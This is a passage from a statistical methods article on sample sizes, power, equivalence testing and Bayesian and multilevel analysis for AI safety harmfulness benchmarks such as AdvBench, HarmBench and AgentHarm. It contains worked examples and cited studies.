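| Behaviours, all refused | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |

The Wilson interval given earlier for 20 refusals reached 16% because it is two-sided, which means it uses a stricter limit at each end. If a model refuses all ten attempts at each of 20 behaviours, the bound for a claim about new requests is still 13.9%, because n is the number of behaviours, not responses.

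Kaur uses the same reasoning to argue that safety benchmarks are more useful than their critics say. The *false certification* probability is the chance that a model with a given harm rate gives no harmful responses on the whole test. For a model with a 1% harm rate, this probability is below 5% if the test has at least 299 prompts, as seven of the eight suites do.

A clean result can also be expressed as a change in odds. Before the test, someone might consider a harm rate of 1% and a rate of 0.5% equally likely. Each refusal is slightly more probable under the lower rate, so a clean run shifts the odds by a factor of (0.99/0.995)ⁿ. After 138 refusals the odds on the higher rate have halved. The table gives the number of prompts needed for each claim, if the model refuses them all:

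| Claim | Harm rate of 1% | Harm rate of 0.1% | Harm rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds on this rate, against half of it, fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| False certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Odds on this rate, against half of it, fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |

AdvBench's 520 prompts support all three claims at a rate of 1% and none at 0.1%. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would give no harmful responses on AdvBench 59.4% of the time. Kaur calculates that even 100,000 prompts could not halve the odds if a category of harm is rarer than about 1 in 70,000. The case for safety would then need other kinds of evidence.

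Better attacks can provide more evidence than additional prompts. Suppose an expert's attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold, which Kaur estimates is equivalent to the evidence from about 4,400 ordinary prompts for a harm rate of 0.1%. An attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones provides little evidence, since its failure would cut the odds by only a third. These rates are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain. Estimating the 90% requires testing the attack on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, and Kaur found that laboratories almost never publish the result.

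Kaur's sample sizes assume that the prompts are independent, but prompts built from one template are not. They also assume that the judge applies one fixed rule, since a stricter judge would find a higher harm rate. Kaur also assumes the harm rates, because published estimates for leading models are sparse. The suites do not all measure the same thing. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe and test for excessive refusal, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice exam.

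The bound also applies only to requests like those in the benchmark. Kaur found that prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench were more than three times as similar to each other as to 9,089 real user queries. Most of those queries came from ordinary use, so the gap does not measure how closely the benchmarks resemble real attempts at misuse.

### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

A small study can miss a real effect, and when it does detect one, its estimate is usually too large, because only a large observed difference can reach significance.

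With 20 different behaviours per condition, the smallest gap that can be significant under Fisher's test is 25 percentage points (5 harmful responses against none). If the true rates are 20% and 30%, the test gives a significant result about 6% of the time. The average gap in those significant results is 36 points, more than three times the true gap, and in about 2% of them the more harmful condition looks safer.

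Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call the overstatement a Type M (magnitude) error and a wrong direction a Type S (sign) error. For an unbiased, normally distributed estimate, both depend only on the power:

| Power | Average exaggeration of significant results | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.12 times | almost none |
| 50% | 1.4 times | almost none |
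| 17% | 2.5 times | 1% |
| 10% | 3.7 times | 5% |
| 6% | 9.7 times | 24% |

The last row comes from a real study, which reported that women's voting preferences differed by 17 percentage points between phases of the menstrual cycle (standard error 8.1 points, p = 0.035). Polls suggest that few voters change their minds during a campaign, so Gelman and Carlin took 2 points as the largest plausible difference. If the true difference were 2 points, a significant result from such a study would be in the wrong direction nearly a quarter of the time.

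Gelman and Carlin argue that luck is the better explanation for a significant result from a tiny sample if the effect would have to be implausibly large to show up. Researchers sometimes find such a result especially impressive because only a large effect could show up in so small a sample, but Gelman and Carlin consider this a mistake.

The same bias affects planning, because a team that bases its sample size on a striking pilot result is probably relying on an overstated effect and will choose too small a sample. The team can use the pilot to estimate the spread of scores, but it should take the effect size from elsewhere, such as a review of similar experiments. Gelman and Carlin also advise against planning around the smallest effect that would matter if the true effect is likely to be smaller. This advice is less persuasive for safety work, where a company may not need to detect a one-point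 rise in compliance but may have a strong interest in catching a ten-point rise, even if one is unlikely.

*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, by Lakens and colleagues, argues that instead of calculating these error rates, researchers should test whether an effect exceeds a stated minimum and report the *critical effect size*. This is the smallest observed effect that would be significant, which is 25 points in the example with 20 behaviours. *Type S and M Errors as a "Rhetorical Tool"* (Lakens, 2025) includes a reply from Gelman, who still recommends calculating the error rates before any study and tells students never to collect data without simulating it first. The dispute matters little to a team with 20 behaviours, because both sides agree that a significant estimate from a weak design is probably inflated. The critical effect size is easier to calculate than the error rates because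 it doesn't require a guess about the true effect.

### Power calculated from the observed effect

After a non-significant result, researchers are often tempted to ask what power the study had, and to answer by entering the observed difference as if it were the true one. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, call this approach "fundamentally flawed". The resulting *observed power* is only the p-value in another form. For a z-test, the conversion is:

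| p-value | Observed power |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 73% |
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.20 | 25% |

*Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* explains the middle row. If p is exactly 0.05, the observed difference lies on the cut-off. If that were also the true difference, half of repeated studies would land above the cut-off.

Observed power is therefore below 50% for every non-significant result, however large the study. A researcher could always use it to claim that the study was too small to find the effect, and Gelman and Carlin describe it as an alibi. For significant results, an exaggerated effect estimate makes the study look more powerful than it was.

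*The Use of "Post-Hoc Power" Calculations* (2026) argues that critics have gone too far and that doing a power calculation after the data are in does not make it invalid. This is right, but it does not justify using observed power. Calculating what a finished study could have detected is reasonable if the effect size comes from outside the study, as in Gelman and Carlin's voting example.

### What "no significant difference" means

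Suppose a model responds harmfully to 8 of 40 behaviours before fine-tuning and to 10 of a different 40 afterwards. Fisher's test gives p ≈ 0.79, but a comparison this small cannot show that the fine-tuning was harmless.

A confidence interval shows the uncertainty in the estimated difference. The Agresti-Caffo interval adds one harmful and one harmless response to each condition before applying the ordinary large-sample formula, which makes it more accurate in small samples. Here it runs from −13 to +23 points, so fine-tuning might have more than doubled the compliance rate or cut it by more than half.

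*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a study of biases that language models do not mention in their reasoning, uses this interval and also reports minimum detectable effects for McNemar's test. Of its 52 detected biases, 17 have intervals that include zero. One likely reason is that the interval treats the two sets of answers as independent, while McNemar's test uses the pairing.

Some recent papers do not treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of −0.16 across six models (p = 0.77), with an interval from −0.85 to +0.70, and calls the result inconclusive. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), which studies how different models handle the same stored memories, found a difference of 0.009 on 172 pairs. It approximated the minimum detectable effect as 2.8 times the standard error,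 where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84 from the first calculation. The result was 0.033, which is larger than the observed difference, so the paper concludes that it cannot distinguish a small effect from none.

To show that a difference is negligible, a team needs an *equivalence test*. The team first chooses a margin, the largest difference it would regard as unimportant. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least as large as the margin, so anyone who claims that nothing changed must provide evidence for it. The usual procedure runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

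Small samples rarely pass. With 8 harmful responses out of 40 in both conditions, the observed difference is zero, but the 90% interval still runs from about −15 to +15 points. If the team had chosen a margin of 10 points, it could not claim equivalence even with identical results. These are the approximate numbers of behaviours per condition needed for 80% power with that margin, when the true rate is 20% in both conditions:

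| Design | No change of 10 points in either direction | No rise of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Different behaviours | 275 | 198 |
| Same behaviours, 10% change label | 86 | 62 |

The last column is for a *non-inferiority test*, which checks only one end of the margin. It suits most safety claims, since it isn't a problem if fine-tuning makes a model safer. Pairing helps a lot here because few labels change when the conditions are alike.

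The team must base the margin on how much extra harm would be acceptable and set it before seeing the results. Otherwise it could pick a margin just wide enough to contain its interval. A margin of 10 points may be tolerable for rude messages but not for help with weapons. For the most serious harms, any acceptable margin would be too narrow for a test on a few dozen behaviours to establish equivalence.

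### How recent studies plan their samples

In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested whether 15 AI agents that operate a computer disclose private information to the wrong people. The paper's appendix on statistical power, which is unusual in this field, gives minimum detectable effects of 11.7 points for the main study's 117 scenarios, 17.2 for a follow-up with 50, and 26.1 for a subgroup of 18. Goel and Gurevych therefore treat subgroup comparisons as descriptive. When later experiments with 12 to 22 usable runs per condition found no significant differences, they wrote that the results establish no detectable difference "rather than equivalence".

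However, the figures in the appendix are too small for the test it names, a comparison of two independent groups. They match a formula for comparing one group with a fixed, known rate. The formula uses *Cohen's h*, a measure of the difference between two rates:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

For one group of n compared with a fixed rate, the smallest detectable h is 2.8/√n, which is 0.26 for 117 scenarios. For two groups of n, it is 2.8 × √(2/n), which is 0.37 for 117 scenarios each. Starting from the 65% leakage rate that the appendix's figures imply, an h of 0.37 is a difference of about 16 percentage points, compared with 11.7 for an h of 0.26. Neither formula fits exactly, because all the agents faced the same scenarios. Comparing two agents therefore calls for a paired test, and its sensitivity depends on how often their outcomes differ.

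A second table in the appendix reports power calculated from the observed differences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked more often when the agent used a real screen interface than when it read a text description of the same applications, and the table gives a power of 0.999 for this comparison. That figure assumes 50 runs, but only 10 runs with the screen interface got far enough to count, and 8 of those leaked. The published rates imply 54 leaks in 99 usable runs with the text description. Treating the two sets of runs as independent, Fisher's test gives p ≈ 0.18. Goel and Gurevych warn about the small counts and call the evidence suggestive, which describes it more fairly than a power of 0.999.

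The one-group formula also appears in other safety papers. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) tested whether an added safety layer makes a model refer users in crisis to human help more appropriately. It planned its sample size in advance, which is good practice, and calculated that McNemar's test with h = 0.20 would need 197 conversations per model. The one-group formula gives the same number. With 2.8 replaced by the more precise 2.802, (2.802/0.20)² is slightly over 196, which rounds up to 197. But h alone does not determine the power of McNemar's test. If the rate of appropriate responses rose from 20% to 28.5%, h would be 0.20, and the study would need about 90 conversations if every change were an improvement and about 400 if the two sets of outcomes were unrelated.

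*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) measures how often a judge changes its verdict when someone rewords its instructions, beyond the changes that happen when it runs again with the same instructions. The paper calculates that detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes 185 items and detecting a rise from 5% to 8% takes 477. It calls the formula conservative, but the formula treats the 5% as known. If both rates come from the same items, the first comparison could need from about 155 to 440 items.

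All these calculations take the number of independent observations as given. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, shows how much can depend on it. GSM-Symbolic is a mathematics benchmark with many variants of each question template. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems from it and measured how much one model's score varied:

| Templates | Problems per template | Standard deviation of the score |
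|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 points |
| 50 | 2 | 3.9 points |
| 20 | 5 | 6.6 points |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 points |

If each model took a separately drawn set of 100 problems, the minimum detectable difference would be about 11 points if the problems came from 100 templates and about 36 points if they came from ten.

Qiu mainly asked whether a team can predict this loss before it runs the evaluation. The team estimates the correlation within templates from a pilot study, then applies the design effect with a correction for drawing from a limited pool. With a pilot based on 15 questions, the predicted standard deviation for ten templates was 3.49 times that for 100, and the measured ratio on other questions was 3.52. Those are medians over 20 repetitions, and single predictions were off by up to 16%. Pilots with six questions were much less reliable. Without the correction for the limited pool,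 the predictions were 13% to 21% too low.

In Qiu's worked example, a team with 100 problems wants a standard deviation of at most 4 points. The predicted standard deviations for the four designs are 2.6, 3.9, 6.4 and 9.1 points, so the team needs at least 50 templates. With only 20 templates, writing ten problems per template instead of five would lower the standard deviation by only about 2%.

A pilot on this scale required more model responses than the evaluation itself (2,560 against 1,600), so it is worth running only when a team will reuse the estimate. A team can also use earlier results instead of a pilot. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks from 12 software projects, published results from three earlier systems predicted the precision for a typical new system nearly as well as results from ten. The predictions were not accurate for every system, because the correlation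 depends on the model as well as the benchmark.

Many harmfulness benchmarks also contain variants of the same item, although Qiu did not test any of them. Goel and Gurevych's 117 scenarios are variations on 28 hand-written seeds, and AgentHarm's 176 public tasks are 44 behaviours, each worded four ways. If responses to different wordings of a behaviour were as strongly correlated as those to Qiu's mathematics variants (0.74), the 176 tasks would provide about as much information as 55 independent tasks.

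## When does a Bayesian or multilevel model do better?

Fisher's test gives p = 0.082 when 9 of 20 responses are harmful under condition A and 3 of a different 20 are harmful under condition B. This p-value isn't the probability that A is no more harmful than B. A Bayesian analysis can give that probability if the team first states how plausible it considers each possible compliance rate. A multilevel model, which need not be Bayesian, describes in a single analysis how scores vary between behaviours, generations and trained models.

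### Two rates, step by step

A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution for the true compliance rate before the data arrive. The data turn it into a *posterior*. For yes-or-no labels the usual prior is a beta distribution, written Beta(α, β), which acts like a record of α harmful and β harmless responses. Updating it means adding the new counts:

Beta(α, β) becomes Beta(α + harmful responses, β + harmless responses)

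Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. It gives these results for the example:

| | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Posterior | Beta(10, 12) | Beta(4, 18) |
| Posterior mean | 45% | 18% |
| 95% interval | 26% to 66% | 5% to 36% |

To compare the conditions, the team draws a few thousand pairs of rates, one from each posterior, and subtracts B's rate from A's. A's rate is higher in 97.8% of the pairs, which estimates the probability that A is more harmful. The middle 95% of the differences runs from about 1 to 52 percentage points. Given the prior, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies in this *credible interval*. People often mistakenly interpret a confidence interval this way.

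The same draws also give the probability that the difference is at least a given size, which a p-value does not. There is about a 90% probability that A's rate is at least 10 points higher, and about a 71% probability that it is at least 20 points higher. A company that would delay a release over a 10-point rise can use the first figure directly.

Independent uniform priors give no probability to the two rates being exactly equal, so the 97.8% holds only if they differ at least slightly. Howard (1998), in *The 2 × 2 Table*, limits the argument to such cases and excludes those where there may be no effect at all, such as a test of a homeopathic remedy. A harmless-looking change to a system prompt might also have no effect. If the team gives "no effect" a prior probability of 50% and otherwise keeps the uniform priors, the data lower that probability only to 27%, and the probability that A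 is more harmful is 71%.

A p-value depends on when the team planned to stop testing, but a posterior does not. Howard's example has 3 successes out of 18 in one group and 7 out of 12 in the other. One version of the one-sided p-value is 1.23% if the group sizes were fixed in advance, and 0.90% if the researchers sampled until the groups had 3 and 7 successes. With uniform priors, the posterior probability that the first group has the higher rate is 1.07% in both cases. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) uses this flexibility to choose which prompt to sample next, and needed fewer responses than sampling every prompt equally. It computes a separate posterior for each prompt, so its results don't measure uncertainty about new prompts. A team that stops as soon as the probability looks convincing will also raise more false alarms than one that fixes its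 sample size.

### The prior hidden in Fisher's test

In 1969 the statistician Patricia Altham showed that Fisher's one-sided p-value is a posterior probability under an odd prior. Agresti and Hitchcock's *Bayesian Inference for Categorical Data Analysis* describes this prior as favouring the null hypothesis. In the example, it amounts to starting condition A with only one harmless response and condition B with only one harmful response. The posteriors are then Beta(9, 12) for A and Beta(4, 17) for B, and the probability that B is the more harmful condition is 4.1%, which equals Fisher's one-sided p-value.

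The uniform priors instead give 2.2%. Altham proved that a more balanced prior of this kind always gives a smaller figure than Fisher's test, and that the gap is at most the probability of the observed table under the null hypothesis (here 3.4%). This also shows why Fisher's test is conservative.

Altham found a similar result for paired labels in 1971. The one-sided p-value from McNemar's exact test equals the posterior probability that the true difference runs opposite to the observed one, under a prior that adds one imaginary discordant pair against the observed direction. If the prior is uniform, which adds one imaginary pair in each direction, that probability equals the one-sided mid-p value instead. For example, if seven behaviours are harmful only under A and one only under B, both are 5/256, or 2.0%. A team that prefers mid-p to the exact test is therefore in effect using a uniform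 prior.

### How much does the prior matter?

These are the results for 9 of 20 against 3 of 20 under five priors:

| Prior | Probability that A is more harmful |
|---|---|
| Uniform, but weighted towards similar rates | about 95% |
| The prior that matches Fisher's test | 95.9% |
| Beta(1, 9) for each rate | 97.2% |
| Uniform | 97.8% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 98.2% |

Beta(1, 9) would suit a team whose earlier models complied with about 10% of requests. The first row follows Howard's argument. Independent priors imply that learning one rate would not change our estimate of the other, which is hard to believe for a model before and after fine-tuning. Howard therefore multiplies the prior by a factor that shrinks as the difference between the two rates grows. For small samples, an analysis with Howard's recommended prior is more cautious than Fisher's test.

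Critics object that any prior is arbitrary. Fisher pointed out that a uniform prior for the rate is not uniform on other scales, such as the log odds, so no single prior represents having no opinion. Bowyer and colleagues reply that broad priors let the data determine the error bars, and that informative priors are risky because the right information is seldom available. They also applied the uniform prior to data simulated from rates that clustered near 17%, 50% or 83%. The intervals for a single rate were too wide in small samples, but the problem shrank fairly quickly as the sample size increased.

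That reply is convincing for middling rates but weaker for rare harms. When Bowyer and colleagues fixed the true rate, they kept it between 5% and 95%. If a model's true compliance rate is 1%, the uniform prior's 95% interval from 20 behaviours contains it only about 82% of the time, because a single harmful response raises the interval's lower end to 1.2%, above the true rate.

The prior matters most when a model refuses everything. After 20 refusals, the 95% upper limit on the compliance rate is 13.3% with the uniform prior, close to the exact bound of 13.9%, and about 9% with the Jeffreys prior. A developer who used a Beta(1, 99) prior because earlier models complied about 1% of the time would report 2.5%, but the upper limit under that prior was already 3.0% before any testing. A safety claim that relies on such a prior is mostly a claim about the earlier models, so the report should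 also give the limit under a broad prior.

### Paired and clustered responses

Bowyer and colleagues make their strongest case for Bayesian intervals when the data have more structure than two independent counts. For paired labels, their model puts a uniform prior on each condition's rate and a prior favouring positive values on the correlation between the two outcomes for the same question. The program draws 10,000 combinations of two rates and a correlation, and weights each by how well it predicts the four counts in the paired table. In small simulated samples, these intervals contained the true difference about as often as they should, while the non-Bayesian intervals contained it much less often.

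The simulated data came from the same priors that the analysis used, which favors the Bayesian method. In further simulations with fixed true rates, the paired Bayesian and normal-theory intervals performed similarly when the two rates were equal, but the Bayesian intervals were more reliable when the rates differed.

For clustered questions, each cluster has its own success rate, which comes from a beta distribution around the overall rate θ:

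cluster's rate ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))

A small d means that clusters differ a lot. The intraclass correlation is 1/(d + 1), so the earlier example with ρ = 0.6 has d = 0.67. The program estimates d along with θ, so the interval reflects uncertainty about the clustering. In the simulations, only this method had the right coverage at every sample size. Intervals based on the clustered standard errors that Miller recommends were too narrow in small samples.

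### What a multilevel model does

The clustered model is a simple multilevel model. A fuller one for harmfulness could describe the log odds of a harmful response as a sum:

log odds = overall level + effect of the condition + effect of the behaviour + effect of the trained model

The multilevel model treats the behaviour effects as draws from a shared distribution and estimates its spread. It does the same for trained models, if there are several per condition. The remaining variation, between repeated responses to one behaviour, comes from the randomness of generation. The team can add covariates, such as the harm category or the prompt's language.

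A Bayesian or multilevel model estimates each behaviour's rate partly from the data on other behaviours, which statisticians call *partial pooling*. Suppose the overall compliance rate is 30% and the correlation between responses to the same behaviour is ρ = 0.6. If a behaviour draws ten harmful responses out of ten, its estimated rate is (10 + 0.2)/(10 + 0.67), or 96%. With two out of two, the estimate is only 82%, because two responses are weaker evidence. Averaging by behaviour would give 100% in both cases.

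Pooling can hide a category in which a model is unusually harmful. Suppose a model complies with about 5% of requests in most harm categories, and the estimated spread between categories gives that average the weight of 20 requests. If the model then complies with four of eight requests about weapons, the pooled estimate for weapons is (4 + 1)/(8 + 20), or 18%. That estimate is sensible if the four were bad luck, but dangerously low if the model really does comply more often with requests about weapons. The raw count should therefore appear next to the pooled estimate.

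Multilevel models also work for graded scores. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), a study of jailbreaks across languages and types of input, fitted one to harm ratings on five levels, from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful". The model uses only the order of the levels and estimates the cut-offs between them, so it does not assume equal steps. The Mann-Whitney test doesn't either, but the model can include several factors at once. For yes-or-no outcomes, the study also tested whether the effect of language depended on the attack strategy and the harm category.

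### HiBayES

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute for Bayesian multilevel models. They say that it gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, and compare it with simpler methods in three examples:

| Example | Simpler method | Multilevel model |
|---|---|---|
| One model on 1,257 coding and 6,768 reasoning items | The overall average leans towards reasoning, which has more items | The overall estimate lies midway between the two, with a much wider interval |
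| Two models on four benchmarks | t-tests find differences on two | Finds the same two differences |
| Four models on 165 agent tasks, ten runs per task | A model without separate success rates for each task fits worse | A model with separate rates fits better and shows a benefit from more reasoning effort |

The third example is the most relevant to harmfulness because its agents tended to succeed on every run of a task or on none, much as a model may always refuse one request and always fulfil another. The first example is less persuasive, because averaging the two domain averages would also put the overall figure midway between them.

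None of the three examples tests the claim about fewer than 20 data points, since even the agent example has 11,650 runs. Priors would matter far more in a small study. In the first example, the prior for the spread between domains is concentrated near 0.1 on the log-odds scale, or two to three percentage points. With thousands of items, the data outweighed this prior, and the estimates were 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. If each domain had 20 items, with 9 correct in one and 17 in the other, a rough calculation suggests that the same prior would shrink the 40-point gap to about 2 points.

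Luettgau and colleagues answer the objection about priors by saying that the choices are at least explicit, so others can criticise them. They recommend using mildly informative priors and checking beforehand that these imply plausible results, a step that would be essential here.

Their rule for comparing two models also needs care. Under it, two models are different if their 95% intervals do not overlap, and equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other. The intervals for A and B in the first table of this section overlap, so the rule would not classify them as different, even though the interval for their difference excludes zero. The equivalence criterion is riskier. With 8 harmful responses out of 40 in one condition and 2 out of 10 in the other, the first interval (about 11% to 35%) lies inside the second (about 6% to 52%). The conditions would count as equivalent mainly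 because one of them had so little data. Comparing an interval for the difference with a margin set in advance avoids both problems.

### NIST's mixed models

Keller and colleagues fitted *generalised linear mixed models*, a standard form of multilevel model, to results from 22 leading models on three benchmarks. Their estimates of generalised accuracy were close to the simple averages, but the intervals were narrower. On GPQA-Diamond, simple averages gave the widest intervals, an approach that used repeated trials without a regression gave narrower ones, and the mixed model gave the narrowest. They say this advantage holds only if the mixed model is well specified.

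The mixed models also separated variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about reading tables and one about judging logical arguments. They were more consistent on each table question, but their scores varied more between table questions. In harmfulness tests, the same split would distinguish a model that reliably helps with a few harmful requests from one that occasionally helps with many, and those two models need different fixes.

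### When an exact test remains the better choice

The gains come from assumptions that are hard to check with only a few dozen behaviours. A mixed model usually assumes that behaviour effects follow a normal distribution on the log-odds scale. Harmfulness data may instead form two clumps, requests the model always refuses and requests it always fulfils, and 30 behaviours may be too few to tell which description is right. There are usually even fewer trained models. With three random seeds per condition, and assuming seed effects are normal, the true standard deviation between seeds could plausibly be anywhere from half the observed value to six times it, so the prior largely determines the answer.

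The effect of unchanged behaviours on the evidence for a difference depends on the model. McNemar's test does not use them. Altham also analysed a model in which each behaviour has its own compliance rate and the condition shifts every behaviour's log odds of compliance by the same amount. In that model, the evidence for a difference weakens as more behaviours keep the same label. Both analyses are defensible, and the data are of little use in choosing between them.

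An exact test is better for a single planned comparison of two conditions, with one response per behaviour and nothing to adjust for. A multilevel model has no extra information to use, and readers can check the exact test from four counts without accepting a prior. The exact test is also better when the team must guarantee a limit on the false positive rate, because a Bayesian interval with good coverage on average over its prior can still have poor coverage at some true rates. If every behaviour has the same number of generations, a multilevel model still adds little, because the team can average the generations for each behaviour under each condition and use the signed-rank test.

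A multilevel model is worth using when the numbers of generations are unequal, when the study has many behaviours and several trained models or harm categories, or when the aim is to measure the variation itself. The team should then fix the priors in advance, along with the judge and the cut-off, because choosing priors after seeing the scores is as easy to abuse as choosing a test after seeing them.
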